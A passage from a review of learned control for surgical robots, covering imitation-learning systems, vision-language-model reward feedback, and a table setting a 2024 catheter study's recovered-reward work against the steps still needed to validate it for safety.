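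Research systems go further, and the leading ones learn largely by imitation. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot on recorded demonstrations with descriptions in words. The robot then clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders, outside the body, without help. All eight procedures succeeded, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%.

*DINO-CVA* (Fekri, Roshanfar and colleagues, 2025) also used imitation, to steer a heart catheter in a phantom. An expert steered the catheter to each of nine targets five times. The researchers recorded only the forward movements because pulling back would have made the data less consistent, so the recordings omit the most important thing a careful operator does on meeting resistance.

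A newer approach uses a vision-language model to evaluate the robot's own attempts. *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (Liuchen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model identify the furthest stage each attempt reached, and when, so a failed attempt is still rewarded for a good grasp. The method averaged 75% success on five simulated tasks, and a physical robot picked up a block in 18 of 20 trials. The stages measure progress, so the feedback would not distinguish a gentle grasp from a damaging one. None of these systems depends on a reward recovered from expert demonstrations.

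### The catheter study against the full procedure

The 2024 catheter study is still the clearest medical example of a recovered reward, and most of the procedure remains to be done.

| Step | What the 2024 study did | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirements formally | Defined success as coming within 5 mm of the target, with no safety requirement | A limit on wall force and a tolerated rate of injury |
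| Find omitted hazards | Nothing reported | A count by type of injury and anatomy, using deformable vessels |
| Recover a reward | Fitted one reward for each carotid artery | Features for contact force and distance along the vessels |
| Look for other rewards that fit equally well | Used the same random starting point throughout | Refits from other starting points, or a posterior over rewards |
| Infer limits separately | Not attempted | A force limit based on clinical evidence |
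| Test the reward directly | Judged it by how the controllers performed | Pairs of runs that differ only in the artery or the force |
| Check the controller | Ran 100 simulations per controller in the training anatomy | New patients, force measurements and a directed search for failures |
| Correct or guard | Reduced wrong turns by adding the hand-written reward | A guard that senses force, and a rerun of every check |

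The later studies added force measurements, new patients and a phantom, but the phantom tests used controllers trained on hand-written rewards. No one in this line of work has built a controller from the recovered reward and checked it outside a simulator. The force limit should be set first, because the tests of the reward, the controller and the guard all depend on it. Setting it will require evidence linking forces measured in phantoms to injuries in patients, which the position statement calls an early priority.
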